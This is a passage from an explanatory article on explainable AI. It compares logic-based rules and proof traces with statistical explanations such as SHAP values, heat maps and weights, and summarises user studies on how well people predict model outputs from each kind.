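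The auditor decides whether the hospital may keep using the network. Her main evidence is the error rates, broken down by hospital, age and sex, because they show who is harmed even if nobody has found the cause. The rule about the mark gives her a reason to expect the same failure at any hospital whose scanners leave no mark. A heat map for one patient does little to show who is harmed or where else the network is likely to fail.

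The patient wants to know whether to accept treatment or ask for a second opinion. She can act on a statistic such as "About half the people who get this result do not have pneumonia" without understanding the network. If someone has erased the mark from her X-ray and the label changed, she could also be told that the result depended on the scanner. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts what explanations should do under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Some found SHAP plots confusing or possibly misleading, but the experts also thought the plots could show customers where to inquire further. One expert said customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation", but this was a guess that the excerpted opinions alone cannot confirm.

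### Logic for developers, statistics for everyone

MYCIN's proof traces began as a tool for developers, and traces still serve that purpose. According to *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, the features that justify a diagnosis to a legally responsible doctor also help to debug the knowledge base. Suppose a programmer mistypes a rule in the bank's expert system, so that income counts as low below 200,000 instead of 20,000. The system refuses an applicant who owes 14,000 and earns 60,000. By asking "how", the programmer can trace the refusal to "income is low", and from there to the faulty rule and the figure of 60,000. An attribution that gave high scores to debt and income would look normal, since both should affect the decision.

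Researchers who build software agents use traces in a similar way. A BDI agent is a program organised around beliefs, desires and intentions: it stores information about its surroundings, has goals, and commits itself to plans for reaching them. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents*, propose explaining such agents at three levels:

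| Level | Reader | What the explanation describes |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Developers | Events in the programming language, such as selecting a plan |
| Design | Designers | Beliefs, goals and intentions |
| Domain | End users and subject experts | What the system is required to do |

The explanations all come from one log of the agent's activity. *Towards a Multi-Level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agent Systems* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2023) gives sample wording for an agent that controls a room's temperature. A developer might read that the goal "cool the room" was created with the state "pending", which changed to "executing" once the agent selected a plan. A designer would read one first-person sentence saying that the agent had committed to a desire and formed an intention. The developer can use the detailed version to trace a failure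 to the event that caused it.

The three levels differ in vocabulary and detail, but not in whether they use statistics or logic. The prototype covers the levels for developers and designers but not yet the one for end users, for whom logic-based explanations are usually recommended.

Some questions need both kinds of explanation in one answer. FRANK, a question-answering system that Nuamah and Bundy (2020), in *Explainable Inference in the FRANK Query Answering System*, describe, combines deduction with statistics. Asked for the population of France in 2026, it proceeds as follows:

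1. It looks for the figure and doesn't find it.
2. It replaces the question with questions about the population in earlier years.
3. It retrieves the figures for 2010 to 2018 from the World Bank and Wikidata.
4. It fits a regression to them and extends it to 2026, which gives about 69.2 million.

The explanation describes what FRANK did, how and why, and a graph shows the regression with its data points. Someone who doubts the prediction can check the sources, the choice of years or the fit. The user can also choose any step in the reasoning and set how many steps above and below it the explanation covers. Nuamah and Bundy consider the raw traces suitable for developers who are debugging, but not for lay users.

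One of Nuamah and Bundy's published examples shows, apparently by accident, why the longer explanation is useful. The question is about the 2025 population of the European country with the highest GDP in 2010. The short answer is 8,176,000, but the explanation beside it identifies the country as Germany and gives its population as 85,632,039. A reader who saw only the short answer would have no sign that anything was wrong. However, they did not study users' preferences, so it is unclear how well people cope with the combination.

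Showing both kinds of explanation side by side may not be enough for people to understand a prediction. *XALIGN* (2026) describes a tool that shows feature attributions together with extracted rules. Participants with a background in explainable AI could relate the two more easily than a meteorology data expert who knew less about the methods. All the participants found it easier to see which features were important than why the model made a particular prediction. The experts suggested adding a summary in words.

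### A difference in kind or of degree

One can measure how close any set of facts comes to fixing an output. The averages behind the loan applicant's Shapley values do this, rising from 62.5 per cent with no facts known to 100 per cent once the default is known. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) defines a sufficient set of features as one for which the expected agreement with the original output is exactly 1, the highest possible value. If every possible input has a probability above zero, a set that reaches this value guarantees the output as a proof does, and is therefore a sufficient reason.

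Rules that usually hold come just below it, such as those from Anchors, which *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) used to explain loan predictions. The rule about the scanner's mark is another example. The network labelled 290 of the 320 marked X-rays as pneumonia, so the rule holds for 91 per cent of them, and a true sufficient reason would need some further fact. On this view, "statistical" and "logic-based" are the ends of a range, and an explainer should choose a point on it.

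The best reason to distinguish guarantees from high probabilities is that people can safely chain only guarantees together. Suppose a hospital's new scanner puts the mark on every X-ray. If the mark guaranteed the label "pneumonia", every X-ray from that scanner would get the label. If the rule holds only 91 per cent of the time, we can conclude almost nothing about that scanner's X-rays, because they may be exactly the 30 exceptions. A guarantee is also easier to refute, since a single counterexample is enough.

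Both arguments are sound, because a continuous scale can still have an end point with special properties. The practical choice depends on what the person will do next. A doctor who combines the result with other tests can work with 91 per cent. If a bank promises an applicant that paying off her debt will get her the loan, it needs a guarantee.

### Rules compared with weights

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) is the most direct recent comparison. They trained neural networks to classify wines as high or low quality and mushrooms as poisonous or edible, using six attributes for each. They then approximated each network with a decision tree (rules) and with a linear formula (weights). They chose test cases on which each approximation agreed with the network 90 per cent of the time.

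The 340 participants saw rules, weights or a random mixture of the two. Each predicted the network's output for 40 cases, with feedback, and then tried to reverse the output in 40 more by changing a single attribute. The explanation was visible in some trials and hidden in others. Bin Rawshan and colleagues report these significant differences:

| Task | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output for mushrooms, explanation visible | 78.7% | 65.6% |
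| Predict the output for wine, explanation hidden | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Reverse the output for wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy on the prediction tasks. Hiding the rules reduced accuracy from 78.7 per cent for mushrooms and 74.8 per cent for wine to 63.9 per cent for both. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. People apparently found the rules harder to remember than to read, so a clerk who works from rules should keep them on the screen.

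The researchers attribute the rules' success with mushrooms partly to less linear relationships in the data and partly to a slightly smaller tree. This suggests that the choice of explanation should also depend on the shape of the model's behaviour. The two banks in the earlier example are extreme cases, since a short rule describes one exactly and a weighted sum describes the other.

The poor results for reversing the output suggest caution in using these explanations to answer what-if questions. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also simulated how people reason with the explanations, and found that changing an attribute well past the boundary given in the explanation worked better than barely crossing it. They infer that the approximations put the boundaries in different places from the networks, even though the two agree on 90 per cent of cases.

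Every group in the study saw explanations, so it can't show that either kind is better than none. The researchers also excluded 300 people who failed a comprehension test, so the results may not apply to readers who would have failed it. Some earlier comparisons favoured rules and others favoured weights.

Such comparisons often change the vocabulary along with the form of the explanation. *Beyond Attribution* (2024) used named concepts for both attribution scores and logical explanations. Participants saw an image, a model's prediction and an explanation, then predicted the model's output for new images. Their precision was 8.1 per cent better with sufficient conditions than with attribution scores, and 14.2 per cent better with counterfactual explanations. This is some evidence that the logical form itself helps, although the explanations came from different programs and the researchers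 were testing their own method.

### Predicting a model from heat maps

A heat map can be correct without enabling people to predict what the model will do. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 200 people and a simulated AI that sorted curves into two classes. A peak in one short stretch of the curve meant class A, and a valley there meant class B. The rest of the curve had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the heat map to find the stretch that mattered. Each of four groups saw heat maps that overlapped with that stretch to a different degree. Everyone made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without.

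| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions | People who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Participants given the two least accurate heat maps did little better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. The results were inconclusive on whether 100 per cent overlap helped more than 85 per cent. Even with perfect heat maps, only 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80 per cent right, and many of the others stayed near chance. The heat maps showed participants where to look, but they still had to work out that peaks and valleys mattered. One sentence stating the rule would have told them this, though Baer and colleagues did not test giving them one.

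Of the 23 people who predicted successfully, only 12 stated the right rule. Nine stated a wrong one and two reported no pattern. A test of only prediction or only explanation can therefore misjudge what someone has learned.

Every group in that experiment had a heat map, but *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments that also included people without explanations. One used a network biased by its training pictures of huskies and wolves. After a short training phase with the network's predictions, participants predicted its output for new pictures. Those given uninformative explanations did worse than those given none.

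In other studies, heat maps ranged from slightly helpful to useless. Alqaraawi (2022), in *Understanding the Role of Explanations in Computer Vision Applications*, concludes from several user studies that heat maps improve people's predictions of a network's output "only moderately". *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, found that other kinds of explanation usually did better than heat maps. In an experiment from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), the paper that introduced TCAV, 50 people used heat maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a network. They were right 52 per cent of the time, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

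### Testing a chosen explanation

A test should resemble what the person will do next, and it should include a group that gets the model's predictions without the explanation. The neurosurgeons' study shows why: comparing doctors working alone with doctors who had both would have credited the heat map with an improvement that came almost entirely from the prediction. Five measures cover most purposes:

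1. Predictions. People predict the model's output for new cases, with the output hidden.
2. What-if questions. People say what change would alter the output, and the tester runs the model on the changed input.
3. A planted fault. Some people get a sound model and others a faulty one. A good explanation leads them to reject the faulty model and keep the sound one.
4. Time. The tester records how long people take as well as how often they are right.
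5. Confidence. People rate their confidence in each answer, and the tester compares the ratings for right and wrong answers.

The choice of cases can decide the result of a prediction test. Someone who knows nothing about the pneumonia network but reads X-rays perfectly would agree with it on 76 per cent of the 1,000 X-rays. A tester can separate medical knowledge from knowledge of the network by using equal numbers of four kinds of X-ray, chosen so that the network follows the mark:

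| X-ray | Network's output | Prediction from the mark | Prediction from the lungs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark, pneumonia | pneumonia | right | right |
| Mark, healthy | pneumonia | right | wrong |
| No mark, pneumonia | healthy | right | wrong |
| No mark, healthy | healthy | right | right |

A person who has understood the network now scores 100 per cent, and one who judges only the lungs scores 50.

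The groups also have to be large enough. Baer and colleagues calculated that 50 people per group would give them an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points, assuming individual scores had a standard deviation of 17.3 points. In the group with perfect heat maps, the standard deviation was 23.7 points, which probably helped make the comparison with the next group inconclusive. A trial with ten colleagues can reveal confusing wording but is too small to show that one explanation is slightly better than another.

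Asking people which explanation they like can't replace these measures. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants chose the heat maps that seemed clearest and most accurate, after being told to prefer those that highlighted the relevant pixels. A question like this favours heat maps that match people's own idea of the object. For the pneumonia network, people could prefer a misleading map that outlines the lungs to an accurate one that highlights the scanner's mark.

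People's ratings of their own understanding have a similar weakness. In the experiment with curves, 59 per cent of the group with perfect heat maps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but so did 40 per cent and 37 per cent of the two groups that predicted little better than chance. The ratings were related to accuracy only in the group with perfect heat maps, where the relationship was weak to moderate.

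### Signs of a wrong choice

People may misread an explanation most when it is easy to understand. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues gave 200 people accurate explanations of simple models and asked them to judge statements that either repeated what the explanation contained or went beyond it. People understood feature importance scores and pictures of the model's decision boundary better than counterfactuals and descriptions of the model's structure. But they also drew more unsupported conclusions from the scores and pictures, and those who did so tended to be overconfident. A loan applicant who learns that she would have been approved with less debt might similarly conclude that debt was the most important factor, which the explanation doesn't imply.

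*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that rule-based and example-based explanations often made people rely more on an AI's predictions, even incorrect ones. A doctor who agrees with the network more often after reading its rules may not understand it any better, so the tester has to count separately how often the doctor accepts correct and incorrect outputs.

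Other signs appear when people use an explanation or talk about it:

| Sign | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The person describes only the colours of a heat map | They don't know how to read it | A sentence that names the evidence |
| They can repeat a rule but not apply it to a new case | The rule is too long, or its terms are unclear | Fewer rules, with worked examples |
| They predict well until the explanation disappears | They can't remember it | Keep it visible, or try weights |
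| Their proposed changes don't alter the output | The explanation puts the boundary in the wrong place | Run the model on the changed case |
| They take longer without doing better | The explanation has details they don't need | A shorter version, tested again |
| They are equally confident when right and wrong | They can't tell when the explanation fails | Error rates and a statement of its limits |

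In the experiment with curves, 23 of the 200 participants described only the heat map when asked what pattern the AI used. A follow-up question can also show that an explanation lacks what the person needs. If a patient looks at a heat map of her lungs and asks how often the computer is wrong, she needs the error rates.
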